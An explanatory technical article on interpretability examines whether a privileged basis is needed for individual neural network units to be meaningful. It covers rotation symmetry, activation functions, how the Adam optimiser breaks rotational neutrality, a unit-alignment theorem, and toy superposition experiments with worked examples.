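# Whether a privileged basis is necessary or sufficient for interpreting individual network units

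## Units, directions and what it means for a basis to be privileged

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or an image, through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets the weights that determine these steps, but nobody assigns a meaning to the intermediate lists. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those lists represent.

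One way to interpret a network's activations is to examine each number separately. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected networks trained on text found single values that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Another way is to treat the whole list of numbers as a point in space and look for meaningful directions in that space. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The paper adds that neuroscientists have argued for decades over the same choice between single cells and whole populations.

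A common argument holds that interpreting a network's individual units makes sense only where the architecture sets them apart as a "privileged basis".

### Units, directions and rotations

Suppose a layer has two units. For a given input, it produces an activation vector h = (h₁, h₂), say (3, 1), where unit 1 has the value 3 and unit 2 has the value 1. Plotted with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis, this vector is an arrow from the origin to the point (3, 1). These two axes, one per unit, are the native axes. A basis is a set of axes that gives every point its coordinates, and papers also call this one the native, standard or neuron basis. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) uses the term "activation basis".

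A direction is any line through the origin of this plane, and it usually mixes several units. Reading an activation vector along a direction means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 1) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The native axes are also directions, but they put all the weight on one unit, so reading along (1, 0) returns the value of unit 1. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and a typical direction puts some weight on nearly all of them.

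A rotation turns the axes and leaves the points where they are. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the coordinates of the same input change to (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and (1 − 3)/√2 ≈ −1.41. Its length is still √10, and the distances and angles between any two inputs stay the same. An analysis that uses only distances and angles therefore cannot detect a rotation. De Varda and colleagues point out that this applies to some standard methods for comparing networks with one another and with brains.

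### Two places in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. It then updates these vectors in a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

The layers communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector by multiplying it with a matrix, and adds its result back in. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, block i computes

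r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where r is the residual stream, a the output of the attention layer and m the output of the MLP. The residual stream is thus a running sum, and no activation function acts on its coordinates.

Inside the MLP things are different:

1. A matrix expands the residual-stream vector into a longer one, typically four times as long.
2. An activation function acts on each coordinate of the longer vector separately. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone; many language models use smoother functions of the same general shape.
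3. Another matrix, the down projection, shortens the vector again, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

The MLP activations are the values between steps 2 and 3. They are easy to confuse with the MLP output m, which the down projection produces by mixing all the activations together, and whose coordinates are those of the residual stream. The distinction matters because Arora and colleagues report that earlier studies used MLP outputs as the baseline when they compared "neurons" with other ways of dividing up a model.

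Strictly speaking, a neuron is a unit with its own activation function. Every coordinate of the MLP activations is a neuron, while a coordinate of the residual stream is a unit but not a neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out, but de Varda and colleagues use it for any unit, including those of the residual stream.

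### Features, and the units that respond to them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. The field has no agreed definition more precise than this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons as coordinates of the architecture, while features are "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature. The standard examples are the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier.

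A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Measuring activity along one feature's direction therefore also picks up some of the others, but this does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

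Units can be polysemantic without superposition, although researchers often explain polysemantic units that way. Suppose the two-unit layer can take negative values and represents only two features, "French" along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and "computer code" along (−1, 1)/√2. These directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read exactly, without interference from the other. But French text raises both units, while code raises unit 2 and lowers unit 1. Both units are therefore polysemantic, even though the layer has no more features than dimensions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis.

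We can add a third feature, "poetry", by spacing the three directions 120 degrees apart. This is superposition, and no rotation can give each of the three features its own axis because there are only two axes. An input with only the French feature, at strength 1, has a reading of 1 along the French direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the input has both French and poetry at strength 1, their readings are each 0.5, so the decoder gets the strengths wrong.

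Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the directions of features rather than the behaviour of neurons. They require that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Other papers use the term more loosely. *Toy Models of Superposition* requires only that there be more features than dimensions, and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition", although it defines the two separately.

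### Two senses of "privileged"

A layer has an architecturally privileged basis if the network's operations treat its native axes differently from other directions, so that changing the neighbouring weights cannot compensate for a rotation of the layer's activations.

Suppose first that the layer after the two-unit layer only computes a weighted sum of the two activations, with weights (2, 1). For the input (3, 1) it computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the activations become (2.83, −1.41), and turning the weights in the same way gives (2.12, −0.71). The result is still 7, and the output is also unchanged for every other input, because the change in the weights compensates for the change in the units' values.

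If a ReLU acts on each coordinate first, it leaves (3, 1) unchanged on the native axes, since neither number is negative. On the rotated axes it sets the −1.41 to zero, and the result, translated back to the native axes, is (2, 2). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the network computes, and no choice of later weights can undo the change for all inputs, because the ReLU discards different information on each set of axes. This makes the native axes of this layer architecturally privileged.

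By this test, the MLP activations have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. Elhage and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, list tokens, attention patterns (the weights that set how much each token draws on each earlier one) and MLP activations as the only vectors in a transformer that have one. They define a privileged basis slightly differently, as one where something in the architecture "encourages" features to line up with the axes. That definition includes a prediction about training, which is part of what needs testing. The definition by rotation is safer because it refers only to the operations.

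An architecture can privilege axes other than the native ones. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) describes small networks whose activation function acts along other directions, in one case along 48 directions in a layer of 24 units. Ordinary activation functions act on one coordinate at a time, so the privileged axes and the native axes coincide.

Normalisation is another complication. Before a layer reads from the residual stream, the transformer rescales the vector and, in most designs, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts these gains among the parts of a transformer that privilege the native axes. The 2021 paper folds them into the matrix that follows, so the remaining rescaling is the same in every direction. The residual stream then has no architecturally privileged basis, but the gains are a small exception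 if they are not folded in.

A trained network's native basis is empirically privileged if its axes measurably differ from randomly rotated ones, whatever the cause. A rotation control tests for this by taking the same measurement on the native axes and on random rotations of them, to see whether the native axes stand out.

The residual stream made this second sense necessary. In large transformers, a few of its coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, had expected the coordinates to be arbitrary, in which case a feature should spread over all d coordinates and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each. They tentatively attribute the large values to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. The cause would then be how the network was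 trained rather than what it computes.

"Measurably differ" covers several kinds of difference, some more relevant to interpretation than others. De Varda and colleagues distinguish convergence, where the same axis appears in independently trained networks, from content, where an axis lines up with a property people can name, such as grammatical number. They found both in the residual streams of 12 language models, at levels modestly above those for random rotations. Content bears directly on whether a unit means anything. Convergence is weaker evidence, because the same axis could appear in many networks without anyone being able to describe it. An unusually large value in one coordinate is weaker evidence still.

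A basis can be privileged architecturally without being privileged empirically, or the reverse. The residual stream's basis appears to be privileged empirically but not architecturally. Conversely, an activation function could single out the axes of a layer while training places the features along other directions. Neither sense implies monosemanticity, because a unit can carry more information about a property than a random direction does and still respond to several other properties.

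### What would have to be shown

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) treats a privileged basis as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting neurons. It says that such a basis does not guarantee that features line up with the axes, but calls it "a minimal condition for the question to even make sense". Uninterpretable units in a layer with a privileged basis would show that the basis is not sufficient, while showing that it is not necessary would require finding something interpretable in a layer without one.

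Interpreting a unit means saying what one native coordinate responds to and having grounds for picking that coordinate over a random mixture of coordinates. Interpreting a direction means finding a line through the space by some other method and saying what it tracks. For example, word embeddings have no architecturally privileged basis, yet subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" yields a usable gender direction. This does not settle whether any single coordinate of the embedding means anything.

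Is a privileged basis sufficient to make units interpretable? Is one necessary to interpret a unit, and is one necessary to interpret a direction?

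## The argument from symmetry and what it is taken to prove

The claim that units are worth interpreting only in a privileged basis rests on an argument about symmetry. Spelled out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The operations that write to a layer and read from it are linear, and training can set their weights freely.
2. The weights on either side can therefore absorb any rotation of the layer's axes, and the network still gives the same output for every input.
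3. So the function that the network computes does not determine which directions its units measure.
4. Training has no preference among the sets of weights that compute the same function.
5. So the units of a trained network measure directions that are no more special than random ones.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from step 1 by algebra. Step 4 is a separate claim about training and is easy to leave out.

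### Why a linear layer does not fix its axes

Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, which gives the activation vector h = W₁x, and the next layer multiplies h by W₂. Let R be any rotation. Its transpose Rᵀ undoes it, so RᵀR changes nothing, and we can insert it between the two matrices:

W₂W₁x = W₂(RᵀR)W₁x = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x.

The right-hand side describes a second network, with weights RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ. It gives the same output as the first network for every input, but its activation vector is Rh instead of h.

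Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, conclude from this derivation that a single neuron "could represent any arbitrary feature" without any change in the outputs. This claim is slightly too strong. The first row of R can be any vector of length 1, so unit 1 of the second network can represent any feature that corresponds to a direction in the first network's activation space, but no others.

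In the earlier two-unit layer, "French" lies along (1, 1)/√2 and "computer code" along (−1, 1)/√2, so both units respond to both features. A rotation can carry the French direction to (1, 0) and the code direction to (0, 1). If the neighbouring operations are linear, the rotated network has the same outputs, but its unit 1 responds only to French and its unit 2 only to code. Someone who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell which network was running, and so could not tell whether its units were monosemantic.

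The same algebra applies to the residual stream, although many layers read from it and write to it. Every matrix that writes to the stream absorbs R, and every matrix that reads from it absorbs Rᵀ. In their 2023 paper on the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues made this change to a language model whose normalisation step treated all directions alike, and its prediction error hardly changed. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, describes the same freedom inside an attention head. A head scores pairs of tokens with two matrices, W_Q and W_K, which affect the scores only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Applying the same rotation to the outputs of both matrices therefore leaves every score unchanged.

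A purely linear layer can be transformed in more ways than rotation without changing the function computed. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues apply an arbitrary invertible matrix M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow. Because M can stretch and skew the space, the function does not determine even the angles between feature directions. Transformers divide each residual stream vector by its length before each layer, which removes this extra freedom but still allows rotations.

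### What an activation function changes

With a ReLU between the two matrices, the network computes W₂ReLU(W₁x). For the derivation to hold, applying R before the ReLU would have to give the same result as applying it after. Let R be the 45-degree rotation that turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), and suppose W₁x = (1, −1).

- On the native axes, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0).
- On the rotated axes, (1, −1) becomes (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this alone because it has no negative entry, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

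No choice of later weights can make up for the difference in results, as two more vectors show. On the native axes, ReLU maps (0, 0) to itself and (−1, 1) to (0, 1), so the two remain distinct. On the rotated axes, (0, 0) is unchanged and (−1, 1) becomes (−√2, 0), which ReLU maps to (0, 0). The two vectors are now identical, so no later layer can separate them.

The preceding argument covers one rotation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* considers all invertible matrices. For a given activation function σ, it identifies the matrices A that have a partner B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number qualify. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only reorderings qualify.

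The paper also proves that ReLU's symmetries single out the native axes. If all of these matrices map a finite set of rays onto itself, every ray in the set lies along a native axis. The order and scale of the neurons remain arbitrary. Moving a neuron from position 17 in its layer to another position, or halving its maximum value from 6 to 3, leaves the network's output unchanged if the neighbouring weights are adjusted to match.

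Nonlinearity alone does not have this effect. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, proposes activation functions of the form

f(h) = σ(‖h‖) h/‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. They change a vector's length by a nonlinear rule and keep its direction, so it makes no difference whether a rotation comes before or after. With tanh as σ, for instance, (1, −1) shrinks from length 1.41 to length 0.89 and still points the same way. In a network built from such functions, an engineer can choose new axes after training so that each unit in one layer connects to a single unit in the next, and the outputs stay the same. Bird accordingly regards the individual neuron as an artefact of functions that act on one coordinate at a time.

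### Three conclusions that people draw

Researchers have used the symmetry to support claims of quite different strength.

**A question about a single unit is meaningless without a privileged basis.** Elhage and colleagues write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it "only makes sense to ask" whether a neuron is interpretable when its basis is privileged. Bereska and Gavves agree in their review that "calling basis dimensions neurons has no meaning" in a non-privileged basis, and that a neuron can be meaningful only if the basis directions differ in function from other directions.

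The symmetry does not rule out interpreting individual coordinates of the residual stream. In a given trained model, coordinate 12 is a definite function of the input text. A researcher can collect the texts that raise it, change its value and watch the output, and test the resulting description on new texts. The results hold even though another set of weights would give the same outputs with different coordinates, but they describe only the weights studied, not the input-output function that both sets compute.

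The claim is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's acceptance of the gender direction in word embeddings. A native axis is also a direction, so a question that makes sense for other directions makes sense for it too. If freedom to change the coordinates made questions meaningless, the freedom to skew a linear layer would also make questions about the angle between two feature directions meaningless, yet researchers routinely ask them.

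These passages can be read more modestly as partly about vocabulary, since Elhage and colleagues usually reserve "neuron" for units in a privileged basis. But they also list alignment of features with the axes as a property that "requires a privileged basis". That is mathematically false, because the rotated French-and-code network has one feature per axis even though nothing in its architecture privileges those axes.

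Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2023 that without a privileged basis there is "no reason to expect" individual coordinates to have any particular meaning. The 2022 paper and the review by Bereska and Gavves use nearly the same words elsewhere, so each contains both views. The difference between the views matters because an expectation can turn out wrong. One did in the case that prompted the 2023 paper, where a few residual-stream coordinates had unexpectedly large values.

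De Varda and colleagues write that if the coordinates are fully arbitrary, methods that read single units "recover nothing that a random direction would not". They do not accept that premise, because their own measurements found a modest advantage for the native axes. Brown and colleagues make a similar but less careful claim, that under rotation invariance an individual neuron "does not carry significant information". A random direction usually overlaps a little with many features, so a unit on arbitrary axes still carries some information, though it has no advantage over a random direction.

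The comparison with random directions seems the most useful of the three because it makes clear what to measure. It also correctly applies the condition to the trained network's coordinates rather than to its architecture.

### The premise about training

Up to step 3, the argument shows that the architecture permits any basis. Whether a particular trained network's basis is arbitrary depends on how training selected its weights from the equivalent sets, so the symmetry alone doesn't show that it is.

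*Toy Models of Superposition* passes over this step. The 2023 paper makes it explicit, deriving its prediction "under the assumption that the model chooses an arbitrary basis". Three conditions together are enough to make that assumption true:

- **A neutral start.** The random initial weights are exactly as likely as any rotated version of them. Independent draws from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero have this property. Independent draws from a uniform distribution do not.
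- **A neutral objective.** The quantity that training minimises stays the same under rotation. Prediction error does, because the outputs do. Singh notes that the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights does as well. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would not: the weights (1, 0) have a sum of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation the sum is 1.41.
- **A neutral update rule.** Rotating the weights and then taking a training step gives the same result as taking the step and then rotating. Singh calls this gauge equivariance.

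If all three hold and the network is trained twice on the same data, the second time from a rotated copy of the initial weights, then the second run is a rotated copy of the first at every step, including the last. The two starting points were equally likely, so the two final networks are too. The trained network's native axes are therefore in effect a random draw.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a layer of 1,280 units, the width of the model in the 2023 paper, a randomly oriented feature typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given axis and about 0.1 with the closest one. Among a million such features, the best match between any feature and any axis would be about 0.17. The argument is therefore a good one if training is neutral. In that case, a unit in such a layer should not be expected to isolate a feature,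 and should do no better on average than a random direction.

Plain gradient descent satisfies the condition on the update rule. It moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which is the list of the error's rates of change with respect to each weight. When the weights rotate, the gradient and the step rotate with them. This remains true with momentum, which averages over past gradients.

Adam fails the condition because it divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Suppose a layer has two units with one incoming weight each, and the gradient for these weights is (3, 1). On the first step, Adam in effect divides each entry by its absolute value, so both weights move by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the layer is rotated so that the same gradient becomes (√10, 0), Adam moves only the first weight. In the original axes, that step is along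 (3, 1), not (1, 1). The original and rotated networks computed the same function before the step but generally will not afterwards.

Singh proves that if an update rule uses only the current gradient and applies one fixed function to each entry separately, it respects rotations only if that function is linear. Several other common optimisers, including RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor, fail to respect rotations as Adam does, while Muon and Shampoo respect them. The reason closely resembles the one for activation functions, because a nonlinear operation applied to each coordinate separately picks out the axes whether it acts on activations or on gradients. Adam does respect reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, a symmetry much like those of a ReLU layer.

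Step 4 therefore has no general justification for networks trained with Adam, and experiments on small transformers confirm that training treats equivalent starting points differently. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) rightly argue that the mathematical account of the residual stream is sound as a description of the architecture but does "not take into account the training process".

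When the update rule depends on the axes, the proof that they are arbitrary no longer applies, but features need not line up with them. Adam could favour some bases for reasons unrelated to features. Caples and Neuhaus think Adam does cause alignment but leave the mechanism open. A commenter on their post points out that gradient descent, which is neutral between bases, has no mechanism opposing aligned features, and guesses that a privileged basis created by Adam would survive a later switch to gradient descent.

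The case for privileged layers has a similar gap. ReLU singles out particular axes, so the symmetry argument cannot show that they are arbitrary, but this does not prove that the units on those axes mean something. That conclusion also requires a reason why training would make use of the axes.

### A theorem about layers that act per coordinate

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, supply part of such a reason. They ask when two networks that solve the same task must have the same units. They call two layers weakly aligned if one layer's activations are a linear function of the other's, plus a constant, with no information lost. Two layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, up to a scale factor. Any rotation of a layer's activations preserves weak alignment, but most rotations destroy strong alignment.

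Their main theorem says that weak alignment at two successive layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one. In the version for ReLU, it assumes the following about networks A and B:

- ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.
- The networks are exactly weakly aligned at both layers, for all inputs in the task. The comparison uses each unit's value before the activation function.
- The units that the theorem counts are "used". A unit is used if the task's inputs take it both above and below zero and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. No two counted units in a network may switch on and off at exactly the same places.

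Under these conditions, every used unit of A equals a different unit of B multiplied by a nonzero constant.

The proof tracks the bend that ReLU puts in a unit's response where its input crosses zero. If the next layer uses the unit, that layer's values bend at the same place. A linear map that loses no information can't remove or create a bend. Since such a map connects the next layers of A and B, both must bend in the same places. The input to each used unit of A therefore crosses zero exactly where the input to some unit of B does. If two linear functions (with constants) are zero in exactly the same places, one is a multiple of the other. A second proof, based on curvature instead of bends, covers softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

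The theorem also guarantees more matching units for harder tasks. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and m the fewest used units with which a network of this architecture can reach a given error. If A reaches that error, at least a fraction m/d of its units have a counterpart in B. For example, if the layer has 100 units and reaching that error requires at least 60, then at least 60 of A's units have a counterpart.

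This does support treating neurons as more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but the conditions are demanding. Nobody has measured m for a realistic network. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is probably not tiny in practice, because large models keep improving as they grow and so seem to use the added units. Weak alignment is also never exact in practice. They prove a version that tolerates small errors, but they do not calculate the constants in its bound.

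*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* trained pairs of small image classifiers from different random starts, then connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a matrix. When the matrix could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percent at most layers, but an unrestricted matrix did significantly better. That gap suggests that much of what the networks share does not match unit by unit.

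Yamins and Nayebi also try to explain why weak alignment would arise. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, and no layer contains redundant units, then their units match at all the earlier layers compared, except for a set of weights that a random draw would hit with probability zero. But training does not draw weights at random. They see no reason why it should favour the exceptional weights, but they leave the question open. As in step 4 of the symmetry argument, the mathematics describes the possible weights, and the conclusion depends on which of them training selects.

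For transformers, the theorem covers the neurons inside the MLP and, in a modified form, whole attention heads. Yamins and Nayebi use the symmetry to show why it does not extend to the residual stream. Changing the basis of network A's residual stream with a typical invertible matrix, one whose rows all mix several coordinates, produces a network B that computes the same function and is exactly weakly aligned with A, but no residual coordinate of B is a multiple of any coordinate of A.

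They conclude that researchers must look for privileged axes outside the residual stream. That goes further than the proof, which shows only that B could exist, not that training would produce it. De Varda and colleagues note that the theory does not predict the modest privilege they found in the residual stream. They suggest that some residual stream coordinates may inherit this privilege from MLP neurons. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond much as they do, and if those neurons recur across networks, the coordinate will too.

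Even where all its conditions hold, the theorem shows only that neurons in the two networks match, not that each neuron represents a single concept. Suppose a neuron in network A has a high value before its activation function for both cats and cars. Its counterpart in network B is a constant multiple of it, so it also mixes the two, with values that are high for both or, if the constant is negative, low for both.

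## Toy networks whose neurons stay polysemantic despite a privileged basis

An activation function makes a layer's native axes special, but it does not determine which features training places on them. Checking this in a full-size network is hard because nobody has a list of the features it represents. Researchers therefore also train toy networks on artificial data whose features they choose, so they can use the weights to count the features each neuron responds to.

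If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature changes at least one neuron's value, then at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) derive this from the pigeonhole principle in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, and it holds with or without an activation function. But a layer could also represent fewer features and give each its own neuron, so we need experiments to find out what training does.

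### Copying features through a ReLU layer

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to copy ten features through a layer of only five neurons. Each feature is a number that is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x is the list of features, h the five activations and x′ the network's attempt to rebuild x. W holds one weight for each pair of neuron and feature, and the second step reuses the same weights. Training minimises the weighted squared error

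Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The factor Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It equals 0.75ⁱ, so each feature is three quarters as important as the one before it.

Without the ReLU in the first line, a rotation of the hidden layer would leave the outputs unchanged, and the individual weights in W would be hard to interpret. With the ReLU, the features lined up with the neurons in regular patterns that depended on how often the features occurred. For each value of S, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

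| Chance that a feature is present | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, sharing three features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, sharing five features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, sharing six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 5, sharing eight features |
| 0.04 or less | none | 5, with a pair of neurons for each feature |

The network represents only five of the ten features in the first row and all ten in the last. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features.

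The architecture is the same in every row and only the data differ, so a privileged basis is not sufficient for monosemantic neurons. Better training would probably not have separated the features, since the polysemantic networks had the lowest error of 1,000 attempts. The ReLU still had an effect. When features were common, it led to one neuron per feature, and even when they were rare, each feature typically corresponded to a definite set of neurons.

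### Three features on two neurons

In the second row of the table, two neurons share three features. A simplified version of such a code is small enough to work out by hand. Let each feature be either present (1) or absent (0). Feature 1 adds (1, 0) to the activations (h₁, h₂), feature 2 adds (0, 1), and feature 3 adds (1, 1). The next layer reads them out as follows:

- feature 1: ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
- feature 2: ReLU(h₂ − h₁)
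- feature 3: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

| Features present | (h₁, h₂) | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (2, 1) | 1, 0, 2 |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 2) | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (2, 2) | 0, 0, 3 |

Neuron 1 responds to features 1 and 3, and neuron 2 to features 2 and 3, so both are polysemantic. They also meet Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires that changing a neuron's value affect behaviour connected with both concepts. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes feature 1 from the output when that is the only feature present. When only feature 3 is present, it changes the activations from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which the next layer decodes as feature 2.

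The readings are correct when at most one feature is present. When feature 3 occurs with one of the others, the next layer identifies the right features but doubles the strength of feature 3. The failure is more serious when features 1 and 2 occur together, because the activations are then (1, 1), the same as for feature 3 alone, and no decoder could distinguish the two inputs. If each feature occurs independently with probability 0.01, features 1 and 2 coincide about once in 10,000 inputs.

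A monosemantic layer would give one neuron to feature 1, the other to feature 2, and leave out feature 3. If each feature has probability p, the expected squared error is p for this layer and 5p² + p³ for the shared code. At p = 0.01, the monosemantic layer is wrong once in 100 inputs, and the shared code's expected squared error is about 20 times smaller. The shared code's error remains smaller for any p below about 0.19. Sharing gives a smaller error when features are rare because it causes errors only when two features coincide, while leaving out a feature causes an error every time it occurs.

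The trained networks reach the same three patterns slightly differently, by giving features 1 and 2 opposite weights, such as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which the hidden ReLU turns into (1, 0) and (0, 1). When both features occur at equal strength, their contributions to the hidden neurons cancel, so the network recovers neither feature but does not wrongly output feature 3.

### A task that needs the activation function

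The hidden ReLU has no effect in the hand-built code because no activation is ever negative. Elhage and colleagues describe a related weakness in their copying network: copying does not require a hidden ReLU, which only limits how the layer can store information. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias positive, which moves the neurons into a range where the ReLU does not change their values. One could object that such a layer does not really have a privileged basis.

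Their next experiment avoids the problem with a task that needs the ReLU. The inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each. Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The researchers trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 of the absolute values exactly, and allowed the incoming and outgoing weights to differ.

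The neurons again went from monosemantic to polysemantic as features became rarer. Each neuron served a single feature when every feature was present in every input, and still did when features were present 30 percent of the time. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3 percent, a small number were highly polysemantic and handled the less important features. At 0.1 percent, every neuron was highly polysemantic. This is better evidence against sufficiency than the copying experiment because the network cannot do this task without its activation function.

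Some of these neurons shared their features unequally. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 2 from feature a and −½ from feature b, and outgoing weights of ½ to the output for |a| and 2 to the output for |b|:

- If a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron has the value 2. It adds the correct 1 to the output for |a|, but also adds 4 to the output for |b|, which should be 0.
- If a = 0 and b = −1, the neuron has the value ½. It adds the correct 1 to the output for |b| and only ¼ to the output for |a|.

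Feature a therefore interferes strongly with b, but b hardly interferes with a. A second neuron corrects the strong interference by pushing the output for |b| below zero whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero. Someone analyzing either neuron alone would miss this correction.

Many neurons in the intermediate range had one large weight and several small ones. Their highest activations came almost entirely from a single feature, while their lower activations came from a mixture of features. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most would call it monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already found similar neurons in language models.

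### Shared neurons in a layer with room to spare

Both of these experiments used a layer with fewer neurons than features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are at least as many neurons as features. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random initial weights and the course of training, and is not needed for a low error.

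The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* describes a model with n features and m neurons, where m is at least as large as n. For an input x, the output is ReLU(WWᵀx), where row Wᵢ of W lists the weights that connect feature i to the m neurons. The model has no biases, and every training input contains exactly one feature. Training minimises the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

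The hidden layer has no activation function, so the architecture does not privilege its basis. Instead, the penalty favors the neuron axes, because it is lowest when each feature uses a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* also counts such a penalty as a way to create a privileged basis.

Training affects the weights in Wᵢ in two opposing ways. To rebuild the feature correctly, Wᵢ needs a length of 1, and while it is shorter than that, each weight grows in proportion to its size. The penalty meanwhile shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights larger than

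θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. The threshold θ rises as Wᵢ approaches its full length. With λ = 0.01, for example, it is 0.1 when ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9, and 0.5 when ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.98. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If both weights have the same sign, each feature also triggers the output for the other. This error shrinks the weights until the neuron no longer represents one or both features. If the signs are opposite, the features can share the neuron without this error. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes. A dog gives it the value 1, so the output is 1 for dogs and ReLU(−1) = 0 for aeroplanes. An aeroplane gives it the value −1, and the outputs are again correct. The error and the penalty are the same as if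 each feature had its own neuron, so training does not favour separating them.

With n features and m neurons, the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). This is because there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each pair has a 1/m chance of starting out on the same neuron, and half of those that do have opposite signs. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with 256 features and layers of 256 to 4,096 neurons matched it fairly closely. The layer would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

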